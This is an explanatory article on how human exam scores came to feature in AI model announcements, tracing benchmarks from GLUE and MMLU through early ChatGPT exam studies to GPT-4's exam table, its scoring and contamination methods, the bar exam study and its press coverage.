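# Human exam scores in frontier AI model announcements: their rise and decline

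## Exams as tests of machines before GPT-4

An exam table, published in the announcement of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, lists the model's scores on exams written for people. The best-known one appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. Other developers adopted the format, and within about two years most of them had dropped it. Researchers had been giving machines exams long before GPT-4, and several of the later disputes over such scores had already arisen in that earlier work.

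### Benchmarks and the vocabulary of scores

Developers publish a launch document with each new model, which may be a blog post, a technical report, or a "model card" or "system card" describing the model's abilities and risks. GPT-4 came with both a technical report and a system card. Most of the figures in these documents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models.

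Before 2023 the usual benchmarks tested everyday language. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing language tasks into one benchmark, *GLUE*, with a single overall score. A year later Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on it. The non-experts they recruited online averaged 87.1 after short instructions and 20 examples per task. The best model then scored 83.9, up from 70.0 when GLUE began. About six weeks later a model reached 88.4, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress.

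GLUE had become saturated, meaning that leading models scored so near the maximum that the test no longer separated them. In practice, researchers often used a looser standard and treated the human score as the maximum. SuperGLUE, the replacement, had eight harder tasks. One item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. In less than two years, a model passed the human average on SuperGLUE. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, lists Microsoft's DeBERTa in the lead with 90.3, against a human average of 89.8. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) records that the human entry in the old GLUE ranking eventually fell to 23rd place.

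Few-shot prompting means showing the model a few worked examples before the test question. For a mathematics question, the prompt might contain two multiple-choice problems with their correct letters, then a third with the letter missing. Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that 132 items from a well-known set of pronoun puzzles were in the training text. The researchers had tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

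A scaled score is the share of correct answers after examiners convert it to the exam's public scale, which lets them compare sittings of different difficulty. According to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), about 60 percent correct on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam may become a scaled score of about 133. A percentile is the share of a stated group of human test-takers who scored below a given result, so it depends on who is in the group. A result at the edge of the top 10 percent is at the 90th percentile.

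### From school science to Poland's mathematics exam

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, that "people have been giving human intelligence tests" to machines since AI began, but a machine's result has never meant the same thing as a human's. School and university exams had the same problem, but they also had a pass mark that the public understood.

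Japan's Todai Robot project, named after the University of Tokyo, aimed to build a system that could pass the country's National Center Test for University Admissions. China had a similar project for its own college entrance exam. *From LSAT* (2021) surveys this work and reports that the systems did not do well enough to get into key universities because they struggled with reading that needed common sense. The Todai researchers had modified or annotated some of the questions for the machine.

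The Allen Institute for AI chose an easier exam and kept the original wording of the questions. Its system, Aristo, answered science questions from the New York Regents exams for schoolchildren, such as what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. In 2016 the best score by any system on the eighth-grade test was 59.3 percent. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo scored 91.6 percent on the eighth-grade test and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade test. New York counts 65 percent as meeting its standards and over 85 percent as meeting them with distinction.

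The "A" in that title is based only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up roughly a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. The state's thresholds also apply to a mix of exam and laboratory work, and Aristo did no laboratory work. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the comparison loose, and they ran checks that many later exam results lack. They tested Aristo on exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project started, and it averaged 93.3 percent on the eighth-grade exams. When they added four wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the system, scores fell by about 10 percent.

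Their reason for using a school exam is probably still the best argument for the table of exam scores. They pointed out that language researchers had mostly demonstrated progress on benchmarks the field had created itself, such as GLUE. Outsiders write the Regents exam for purposes unrelated to AI, and anyone can compare a machine's score with a child's. The paper also raises a doubt that it does not resolve. Examiners design questions around human reasoning, so if a computer reaches the answer another way, its score may not be evidence of the skill the examiners had in mind.

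Unlike Aristo, which combined eight question-answering programs and was trained on science questions, GPT-3 was not built for any exam. Brown and colleagues gave it 374 analogy problems of a kind that the SAT, the American college entrance test, used until 2005 ("audacious is to boldness as..."). With several worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 65.2 percent right, compared with an average of 57 percent for college applicants and 20 percent for guessing. It got 59.1 percent with one example and 53.7 percent, below the applicants' average, with none.

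The human average of 57 percent was also less certain than it looked. Peter Turney, who had worked on these analogies for years, explained in *Similarity of Semantic Relations* that it was the average for all the verbal questions on the SAT, so it holds for the analogies only if they are about as hard as the rest. In *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*, from 2004, Turney had already reported 56.4 percent on the same 374 problems with a statistical method, which was not significantly different from the human score. That system could do very little besides word analogies, which suggests that a score on one section of an exam is limited evidence of broader ability.

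### MMLU and the move to exam questions in bulk

The benchmark that brought exam questions into launch documents in large numbers was MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, started from the saturation of GLUE and SuperGLUE. Models had read all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, they argued, and yet the existing tests hardly touched specialist knowledge. (SuperGLUE's designers had left it out on purpose, wanting tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve.)

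Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. The questions covered 57 subjects, and all were multiple choice with four options. Many came from practice material for real exams, including the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for entry to graduate school, the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and the licensing exam for psychologists. Others were written for university courses or for readers of Oxford University Press books. To score a model, the researchers put up to five solved questions in the prompt and counted the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

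GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25 percent. Its scores ranged from 69 percent on US foreign policy to 26 percent on college chemistry. Online workers without special training scored 34.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent, without having any take the test. They used the 95th-percentile score of test-takers where one was available (about 87 percent for the medical licensing exam) and made what they called an educated guess for the other exams.

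MMLU took its questions from exams but left out most of what makes an exam score easy to understand. It had no scaled score, pass mark or essays. Google and OpenAI went on to report MMLU results, but a score such as "43.9 percent on MMLU" was unlikely to attract general news coverage. Taking questions from free online sources also caused problems later, because developers train their models on such text.

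In 2022, Google researchers tested a language model on a national school exam. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a general language model with further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The researchers gave it Poland's National Math Exam, which about 270,000 high-school students take each year. A mid-sized version scored 57 percent, equal to the national average in 2021, and the largest version scored 65 percent. The researchers checked carefully for memorization, but they used a different set of problems, not the Polish exam. They changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that Minerva had solved, and found that it was not clearly better at the originals.

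The Polish result takes up two sentences of the paper. Elsewhere, the researchers wrote that Minerva was "still well below human performance", which seems inconsistent with a score above the national average. They evidently considered the school exam a side note and their mathematics benchmarks the real measure.

### The winter of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its GPT-3.5 models, on November 30, 2022. University exams were about to start, and professors had reason to worry and unpublished questions to test it with. Within about ten weeks, academics outside OpenAI had results from exams in law, business and medicine.

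Bommarito and Katz posted their paper at the end of December. They tested a GPT-3.5 model on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, which is typically half of the total score, using a practice exam they had bought from the body that writes the real one. The model got 50.3 percent right. The average student gets 68 percent, and a passing score is around 58 to 62 percent. The model's results varied widely by subject. It got 63 percent in evidence, where students average 65, but only 35 percent in criminal law, where they average 71.

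The 50.3 percent came from the best of seven prompt styles that Bommarito and Katz tried over 107 runs, in which the model ranked its top three answers. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), Choi, Hickman and colleagues used the same style on 95 law school questions. ChatGPT got 47 right, against 51 when asked simply for one letter, a difference too small to mean much. They suggested, among other explanations, that earlier studies had tested several prompts and reported the best one, which may have scored highest by chance.

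Their own study had the best design of the four. One of them used ChatGPT to answer the final exams of four courses at the University of Minnesota Law School, and the others graded the written exams blind, mixed in with real students' exams. The taxation exam was all multiple choice and needed no blind grading. ChatGPT averaged a C+ and passed all four courses. It came 36th of 40 students in constitutional law, 18th of 19 in employee benefits, 66th of 67 in taxation and 75th of 75 in torts. Its essays were clearly written and stated the law well, but they often failed to apply it to the facts, and on one constitutional law question it clearly identified only one of five issues. On tax questions that needed mathematics, it did no better than chance.

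These classmates were strong, since 99 percent of the school's 2022 graduates had passed the bar on their first attempt. But its professors rarely give a D or an F, and a C+ average would have put a student on academic probation. Kristin Hickman, one of the graders, later told Nelson, in *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*, that ChatGPT "did acceptably but not well", and urged caution about calling it a pass.

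The business school test was much less formal. Terwiesch (2023), in *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, describes giving ChatGPT the final exam of an operations management course at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. According to Poets&Quants' *ChatGPT Just Passed This Wharton Professor's Final Exam*, Terwiesch and his family pasted in the first question at home, and he thought the answer deserved an A+. His overall grade for the five questions was a B to B-minus. The school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reported that the chatbot did worst on a question that needed only simple arithmetic. One professor set the questions and marked the answers knowing they came from ChatGPT, so the grade is more an expert's impression than a measurement.

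The medical result had the most influence on how people talked about AI and doctors, and it is the hardest to interpret. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) used 350 sample questions from the three-step US medical licensing exam, after removing every question with an image. They concluded that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold", which is about 60 percent. But two physicians had sorted the answers into accurate, inaccurate and indeterminate, and the conclusion depends on excluding the indeterminate ones. On the first step, with the original multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT scored 55.8 percent without those answers and 36.1 percent with them. A student would get no credit for an answer that no examiner could interpret, and if the indeterminate answers also earn no credit, only one of the nine combinations of exam step and question format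 exceeds 60 percent.

News coverage left out most of this detail. Fortune (2023) reported the Wharton grade in January along with the weak spots, and NBC's evening broadcast covered the law school study on January 24. The University of Minnesota Law School's *NBC Nightly News Quotes Paper by Profs. Choi, Hickman, Monahan and Schwarcz* (2023) collected headlines including "ChatGPT passes exams from law and business schools" and "ChatGPT bot passes law school exam". One headline included the word "mediocre", but none mentioned the ranking of 75th out of 75. Outlets in China, India and Korea also covered the story.

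By February, reporters had a familiar story to write, in which a chatbot takes an exam that readers respect and the news is whether it passed. The results so far were marginal, and any better model would improve on them. The bar exam was the obvious gap, because GPT-3.5 had failed the multiple-choice half and nobody had published a result for the essays. Bommarito and Katz, relying partly on what they had heard about GPT-4, had written that a language model might well pass within 18 months. Less than three months after that prediction, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed.

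## GPT-4's exam table of March 2023 and how it was produced

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, in a blog post and a technical report, and put the bar exam near the top of both. The blog post, *GPT-4*, describes the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but at human level on various professional and academic benchmarks. The only example in that paragraph is a simulated bar exam, with a score "around the top 10%" of test-takers. The report's abstract uses the same phrase. The wording is slightly stronger in the introduction, where the score "falls in the top 10%".

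Both documents include the full exam table. It has 34 rows, one for each exam or part of an exam, and three columns of scores for GPT-4, GPT-4 without vision (text input only), and GPT-3.5. Fifteen rows are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, single-subject tests for American high-school students that are marked from 1 to 5. The others range from the LSAT, the law school admission test, to three theory exams for sommeliers. The twelve rows below include both strong and weak results, with GPT-3.5's score first and percentiles in parentheses.

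| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213/400 (~10th) | 298/400 (~90th) | 298/400 (~90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (~40th) | 161 (~83rd) | 163 (~88th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 147/170 (~25th) | 157/170 (~62nd) | 163/170 (~80th) |
| GRE Verbal | 154/170 (~63rd) | 165/170 (~96th) | 169/170 (~99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 (~54th) | 4/6 (~54th) | 4/6 (~54th) |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 43/150 (31st–33rd) | 87/150 (99th–100th) | 87/150 (99th–100th) |
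| AP Biology | 4 (62nd–85th) | 5 (85th–100th) | 5 (85th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0th–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics competition) | 36/150 (10th–19th) | 36/150 (10th–19th) | 30/150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |
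| Leetcode, hard (programming puzzles) | 0/45 | 3/45 | 3/45 |

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 rows, the same on seven, and lower on one. On three of the tied exams, AP Art History, AP Environmental Science and AP Psychology, GPT-3.5 already had the top mark. The models also tied on the three tests that depend most on good writing: GRE Writing, AP English Language and AP English Literature. Both got a 2 in AP English Literature, where 78 percent of students get a higher mark.

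The AMC 10 was the one exam on which GPT-4 did worse than its predecessor. It got 5 of the 25 questions right, about what guessing would produce, since each question has five options. On the AMC 12, which is for older students, it got 10 of 25. OpenAI chose the exams and could have left these two out, so it deserves some credit for including them.

The column headed "GPT-4" gives scores for the model with image input, which was still a research preview in March 2023 and not available to the public. People who paid for GPT-4 that week got the model in the middle column, which scored at the 62nd percentile on GRE Quantitative, compared with the 80th for the model with image input.

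The table mattered a lot because OpenAI published so little else about the model. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, training data or training method. *OpenAI*, an entry in a transparency index by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, later marked the company down for not giving details of the data. The technical report included other results, among them scores on seven conventional benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, up from 70.0 for GPT-3.5, but such figures meant little to people outside the field.

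*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and limitations together. That seems fair, though the report did not disclose how OpenAI built the model. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, argues that nobody can judge the significance of the bar exam result without knowing the training data and method. This is perhaps a little strong, since a pass on new questions is evidence of some ability however the model acquired it. But outsiders could not find out how many similar practice questions GPT-4 had learned from.

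### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI disclosed much more about the exams. An appendix to the technical report explains the procedure in enough detail to show where the scores are reliable and where someone had to improvise.

GPT-4 took all of these exams separately from human candidates. OpenAI itself ran every exam except the bar, using either the most recent official past papers or practice exams from 2022–2023 study books it had bought. For each multiple-choice section, it obtained two exams. Staff tried out prompts and settings on the first, then ran the second, held-out exam once for the final score. This improved on the previous winter's studies because it largely removed the problem of lucky prompts that Choi and colleagues had raised.

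The Biology Olympiad and a set of self-assessment questions for physicians had no trial exam. OpenAI ran each once, using its best guess at the right method, which it had worked out on AP Biology.

The multiple-choice prompts were few-shot, with worked examples that included explanations. OpenAI printed the AP Art History prompt in full, and it has five examples. One is about the theme of *No Crying Allowed in the Barbershop*. According to the sample explanation, the title suggests that the barbershop is a masculine space where men must not cry, so the answer is "sexual stereotyping". The exam question followed the examples, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, which gave it room to reason that the original MMLU procedure did not.

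GPT-4 wrote these explanations at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at zero the model takes the most probable one. At 0.3, a second run could produce different explanations and therefore some different answers. OpenAI ran each held-out exam only once, so the table gives no margin of error, and a difference of a question or two between columns may be due to chance.

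OpenAI also disclosed some mistakes. A bug had limited the length of GPT-4's answers on the AMC 10 and AMC 12, so staff fixed it and reran both exams. After the evaluation, they also found that their code had collected answers in two different ways. In most GPT-4 runs, the program took the answer letter directly from the model's explanation. In the other GPT-4 runs and all the GPT-3.5 runs, the model chose its letter in a separate step after the explanation. OpenAI believed the effect was minimal but gave no figures. Some of the table's comparisons mix the two methods, including GPT-4 with and without vision on the GRE.

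OpenAI used a simpler method for written answers. Because expert marking is slow, it ran each question only once, with a plain request to answer it and a temperature of 0.6, without first testing other prompts or temperatures. For exams that reward good prose, including the GRE, AP English and AP history essays, the prompt also contained one high-scoring GRE essay, because GPT-4 otherwise tended to write unnaturally short answers. One or two outside contractors with experience of marking such essays graded them. OpenAI marked the remaining written answers for technical content, following the official guidelines. It does not report mixing GPT-4's essays with students' work, as the Minnesota law professors had done with ChatGPT's, so the contractors may well have known that they were marking a model's essays.

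The text-only models could not see images, so in multiple-choice sections OpenAI replaced each image with a tag and a meaningless filename. On AP Statistics, the answer was often that no graph had been provided and the question could not be solved. As OpenAI pointed out, the text-only scores are therefore a lower bound. For written questions, and for the whole Biology Olympiad, staff described every diagram in words, "as objectively as possible". This let them use a single GPT-4 score in both columns and saved a good deal of marking. But a person had then already read the diagrams for the model, and reading diagrams is part of what a science exam tests.

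The scores came from three snapshots of GPT-4, copies of the model saved at different points in its development. A snapshot from March 1, 2023 answered the multiple-choice questions, and an unfinished one from February 23 answered the written questions. An AP score that combines the two sections therefore mixes results from two versions of the model. The Biology Olympiad result, one of the most impressive in the table, came from a snapshot from December 16, 2022. OpenAI argued, with some evidence, that later training changed the model's abilities very little.

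### From right answers to percentiles

To get from a count of right answers to a score that people would recognize, OpenAI had to imitate each exam's own scoring. The GRE is the easiest case. Its quantitative and verbal sections each have a scale from 130 to 170, and OpenAI used what it called the official formula:

scaled score = share of correct answers × 40 + 130

GPT-4 got 33 of 40 GRE Quantitative questions right, or 82.5 percent, which converts to a score of 163 (0.825 × 40 + 130). Because the scale also spans 40 points, each right answer is worth one point. Without vision, GPT-4 got 27 right and scored 157, so a difference of six questions separates the 62nd percentile from the 80th.

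Other conversions were rougher. For the SAT, OpenAI used a chart from an official sample test that a test-preparation site had republished. For the AP exams, it used a public study site's score calculators, which follow 2019–2020 guidelines, although the written questions were from 2022. The 2022 AMC exams had no score distributions yet, so OpenAI used two from November 2021 and reported the widest range they allowed.

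Percentiles caused a different problem on the AP exams, which have only five possible marks, so many students share each one. In AP Biology, 15 percent of students get a 5 and 85 percent score lower, so a 5 covers the 85th to the 100th percentile. In its bar chart of the results, OpenAI plotted the lower end of every range "to be conservative". GPT-4's 5 in biology therefore appears as the 85th percentile, below its bar exam result, even though 5 is the highest possible mark.

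The same score can also correspond to very different percentiles. GPT-4 got a 4 in both chemistry and Calculus BC. A 4 starts at the 71st percentile in chemistry, where only 12 percent of students get a 5, but at the 43rd in Calculus BC, where 41 percent do. Part of this gap comes from the strength of the students who choose Calculus BC, but a reader of the chart would conclude that GPT-4 was much worse at calculus than at chemistry.

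The Codeforces figure is the least like an exam score. Codeforces gives programmers a rating, similar to a chess player's, that rises and falls with their results. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on ten recent contests of about six problems each, allowing ten attempts per problem. It simulated each contest 100 times, and in each simulation it repeatedly adjusted the rating, as if GPT-4 kept entering the same contest with the same result, until it stopped changing. In about half the simulations the model solved nothing, which gives a rating of zero. The 392 in the table is an average that includes these zeros. GPT-4's best rating on a single contest was around 1,300, which suggests that it could solve some problems but failed on most of them.

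### Questions that GPT-4 had already seen

GPT-4 learned from so much web text that some exam questions were bound to be in it. To find them, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, then searched the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question, about ten words each. If any of the three turned up, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI then scored each exam with and without the contaminated questions and put the lower score in the table.

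That rule sometimes lowered GPT-4's reported score. On AP World History, the model scored a 5 on the full exam and a 4 without the contaminated questions, so the table lists a 4. On SAT Math, the table lists 700 instead of 710.

In the blog post, OpenAI says only that GPT-4 had seen "a minority of the problems" in training. That is true of the exams as a whole, but the share varies widely by exam. OpenAI's check found no contamination in the bar exam or the programming tests, 1 percent in AP Biology, 12 percent in SAT reading and writing, 73 percent in AP US History, 92 percent in AP English Literature and 100 percent in GRE Writing, which has only two questions. OpenAI could not calculate a clean score for GRE Writing or the two AP English exams. Literature exams quote long passages from published books, which may account for much of the overlap.

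The check flagged 39 of the LSAT's 100 questions. GPT-4 did worse on these than on the rest, the opposite of what would be expected if it had been reciting remembered answers. It got 25 of the 39 flagged questions right (64 percent) and 51 of the 61 unflagged ones (84 percent). On the unflagged questions alone, its score would have been 169, at the 97th percentile, instead of the 163 in the table. GPT-4 also did worse on the flagged questions in GRE Quantitative, getting 10 of 14 right, compared with 23 of the 26 unflagged ones.

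OpenAI did not explain this. One possible explanation is that the check covered questions and their accompanying passages but not the answers, so a match may mean only that a reading passage was on the web without a solution. The flagged questions may also have been harder than the rest, in which case GPT-4 would have done worse on them anyway.

On other exams, GPT-4 did better on the seen questions. In the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it got 76 percent of the seen questions right and 60 percent of the unseen ones, though there were only ten of those. In AP Macroeconomics, it got all four seen questions right and 73 percent of the other 26. Because removing the seen questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them, OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results.

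The conclusion is reasonable for the table as a whole, but it depends on the reliability of the search for overlap, which outside researchers soon questioned. OpenAI acknowledged that the search would miss a slightly reworded question. The company also did not check the smaller dataset from the last stage of training, though it thought overlap there was unlikely.

OpenAI stated that it had done no specific training for these exams, but it had added part of the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH, to GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. OpenAI warned about this when it reported the GSM-8K score. It gave no similar warning for the mathematics exams in the table, though GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, so any help was evidently slight.

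### Before and after feedback training

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. It first trained a base model to predict text, then used people's judgments of the model's answers to steer it toward responses that users would want, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The exam table gives scores for the finished model, which raises the question of whether RLHF had taught it to do well on exams.

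To test the effect of feedback training, OpenAI gave the exams' multiple-choice sections to both the base model and the finished model. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the finished model 74.0 percent. On individual exams the two often differed by more than five points, in both directions. After feedback training, the AP Chemistry score rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent and the AP Microeconomics score fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent. Many of these sections have only 30 to 60 questions, so some of the movement is probably noise. In its blog post, OpenAI was less favorable to feedback training, writing that it lowers exam performance without active effort.

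The test could not include written answers, because a base model given a question often does not answer it. On multiple-choice questions, at least, GPT-4's ability seems to have come almost entirely from its training text. This supports OpenAI's decision to combine results from different snapshots, but it also makes the missing information about that text more important.

### The bar exam and the company that helped to run it

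Four outsiders ran the simulated bar exam, the source of the most famous row in OpenAI's table. OpenAI thanks them in its technical report "for conducting the simulated bar exam". Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, both affiliated with CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, had tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the exam in December 2022. Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao worked for Casetext, a company that sells software to lawyers. Arredondo was its co-founder and chief innovation officer, and was also a CodeX fellow, according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023).

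The four posted a preprint in March 2023, later published as *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use in some form, takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, its six essays 120, and its two performance tests 80. In each performance test, candidates receive a file of documents and a small library of legal sources and must write something a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo.

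The researchers took the multiple-choice questions from a practice exam by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the real one. The essays and performance tests came from the July 2022 bar exam. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, which is some evidence that the model had not seen the written questions. OpenAI's own check also found no sign that it had.

Their method differed from OpenAI's. They gave GPT-4 no worked examples, which made the test harder. They ran each multiple-choice prompt three times and averaged the results for this row. But they made the written part easier to handle. Each essay question has several subquestions, and they found that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it saw one at a time, so they split the questions up and lightly reworded each piece into a complete sentence. They split the performance tests in the same way. A human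 candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide up the time and the argument.

| Part of the exam | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance tests | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The total is one point short of the 298 in OpenAI's table. Katz and colleagues explain in a footnote that 297 uses the average multiple-choice result and that the best prompt would give 298 or more. Casetext's own account of the study lists 158 points for multiple choice and 298 overall. The table's most quoted figure appears to be a best-prompt score, although the difference is trivial.

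GPT-4 averaged 75.7 percent on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 68 percent for students. Its best subject was contracts, at 88.1 percent, and its worst was civil procedure, at 61.1 percent, which was also the students' worst. It scored below the student average in torts and constitutional law. When the researchers had it rank all four options, it put the correct one last on about 15 percent of the torts questions.

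GPT-4's essays averaged 4.2 out of 6, and most states regard 4 as a pass. It scored 5.0 for evidence but only 3.9 for trusts and 3.5 for civil procedure. It miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, an old property rule that many law students also struggle with. The performance tests surprised the researchers more. These tests required GPT-4 to use only the fictional sources in the file, and the researchers had expected it to draw on real law, but it mostly avoided doing so.

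Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, marked the written answers. They compared them with sample answers released by state bars, discussed each score, and tried to mark somewhat conservatively. They also showed some of the answers to colleagues, who gave equal or higher marks. The preprint calls these answers "blinded samples", while the published version calls them "selected samples". Katz and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official marking process and encouraged readers to judge the answers for themselves.

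This matters less for the claim that GPT-4 passed than for the claim that it placed in the top 10 percent. The states set their pass marks between 260 and 273 points, and GPT-4 had 157 from the multiple-choice section. It needed at most 116 of the 200 written points to pass everywhere, and it received 140. A place in the top 10 percent leaves much less room for marking error. The researchers wrote only that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent sitting, an estimate that *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* later disputed.

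Casetext had a direct commercial interest in the result. On March 1, 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 launched, it introduced CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers that reviews documents, drafts research memos and helps prepare depositions. Legal IT Insider's *Casetext unveils AI legal assistant* reported that day that the product used OpenAI's "most advanced" model, which Casetext could not name. According to CBA National, the magazine of the Canadian Bar Association, the company had been building CoCounsel on GPT-4 for months under an exclusive deal with OpenAI.

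On March 14 Casetext announced the bar result and, as Ambrogi (2023) reported, confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4. The same day, the law firm Fisher Phillips, which was already using CoCounsel, published a notice titled *Casetext's CoCounsel is Powered by OpenAI's GPT-4* (2023). In the subheading, the firm claimed that the tool "proves reliability" by passing the bar exam in the top 10 percent. But the researchers had tested an early version of GPT-4 with minimal prompting, while CoCounsel combined the model with Casetext's legal databases and search system. Nobody had given CoCounsel the bar exam, and the exam does not test whether software can review a client's contracts without missing a clause.

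Casetext was more careful on this point in its own account, conceding that passing the bar did not mean GPT-4 could replace lawyers. But it compared two different measures when it set GPT-4's "accuracy rate of 74.5%" against the 68 percent of questions that real test-takers answer correctly. The 74.5 percent is GPT-4's share of all the points on the exam, including those for essays (298 out of 400), while the 68 percent covers only multiple choice.

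None of this shows that the researchers inflated the scores. They published GPT-4's written answers online with the marks they had given, which is more than OpenAI did for its other exams. The 2024 version of the paper also used more modest language than the preprint, omitting a sentence that concluded that language models could "meet the standard applied to human lawyers in nearly all jurisdictions".

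## What the press, the public and lawmakers took from the scores

The exam scores were in the news within hours. On the afternoon of March 14, 2023, Mammoth Times' *OpenAI announces smarter AI model called GPT-4* (2023), a short syndicated item, reported that the model had scored in the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the 93rd on SAT reading and the 89th on SAT math. The headline merged the two SAT scores into "better on the SAT than 90% of test takers", which slightly overstates the math result. Few readers would open OpenAI's 34-row table, so what they learned about the scores depended on which ones journalists reported.

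### What journalists kept

The trade site insideHPC quoted OpenAI's own description of GPT-4 in *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023). The article's text therefore included OpenAI's two qualifications, that the exam was "simulated" and that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", but the headline, which is all that many people would have seen, omitted both.

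Fortune's headline, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), was unusual in leading with a weakness. The phrase came from a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called the model "still flawed, still limited". The article described the bar exam as simulated and warned about hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. But the only exams it named were the bar, the LSAT and the SAT, and GPT-4 was at or above the 88th percentile on all of them. It left out weaker results, such as the model's 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature.

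Semafor did report the weak scores the next day. Capelouto (2023), in *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, called the exams simulated and reported that GPT-4 "didn't do great on tests related to writing". The article included the 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams, the lack of improvement in GRE Writing and the poor result on hard programming puzzles, but left out the warning about real-world scenarios. It also quoted Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, who took the results as a sign that the model was "incapable of abstract creativity". That is a lot to conclude from a handful of essays, and it shows that people could read too much into the low scores as well as the high ones.

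Futurism went furthest in the other direction. In *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Just Smoked Basically Every Test and Exam Anyone’s Ever Taken*, Al-Sibai listed the bar, the LSAT, the SAT and the GRE but left out the weak results and the word "simulated". Al-Sibai usefully compared GPT-4's LSAT score of 163 with a human median of 152, but then called the score "almost twice as good" as the previous model's. That fits neither figure in the table, since the scaled score had risen by 14 points and the percentile had more than doubled.

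Al-Sibai also told readers that OpenAI had "undoubtedly" tailored the numbers to look as impressive as possible. But OpenAI's table included poor results, so Al-Sibai's selection of scores was more flattering to GPT-4 than OpenAI's.

InsideHook's *GPT-4 Is Acing Almost Every Higher-Learning Exam* also credited the model with top marks in "simulated bar exams, LSATs, GREs and dozens of other standard tests", although GPT-4 scored at about the 54th percentile on GRE Writing. The article drew on tweets by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, that were themselves a summary, which may explain why it left out this exception.

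BestColleges' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 is Here. It’s Passing More Exams* (2023), an article for prospective students, contained the plainest error. It said that one of GPT-4's biggest accomplishments was "becoming a licensed practitioner of law". No state had licensed GPT-4, and the model had not sat the exam with other candidates. The writer was not uncritical, since the article also warned that GPT-4 still made simple factual and logical mistakes. The writer probably assumed that passing the exam meant holding a license because, for a person, the two usually go together.

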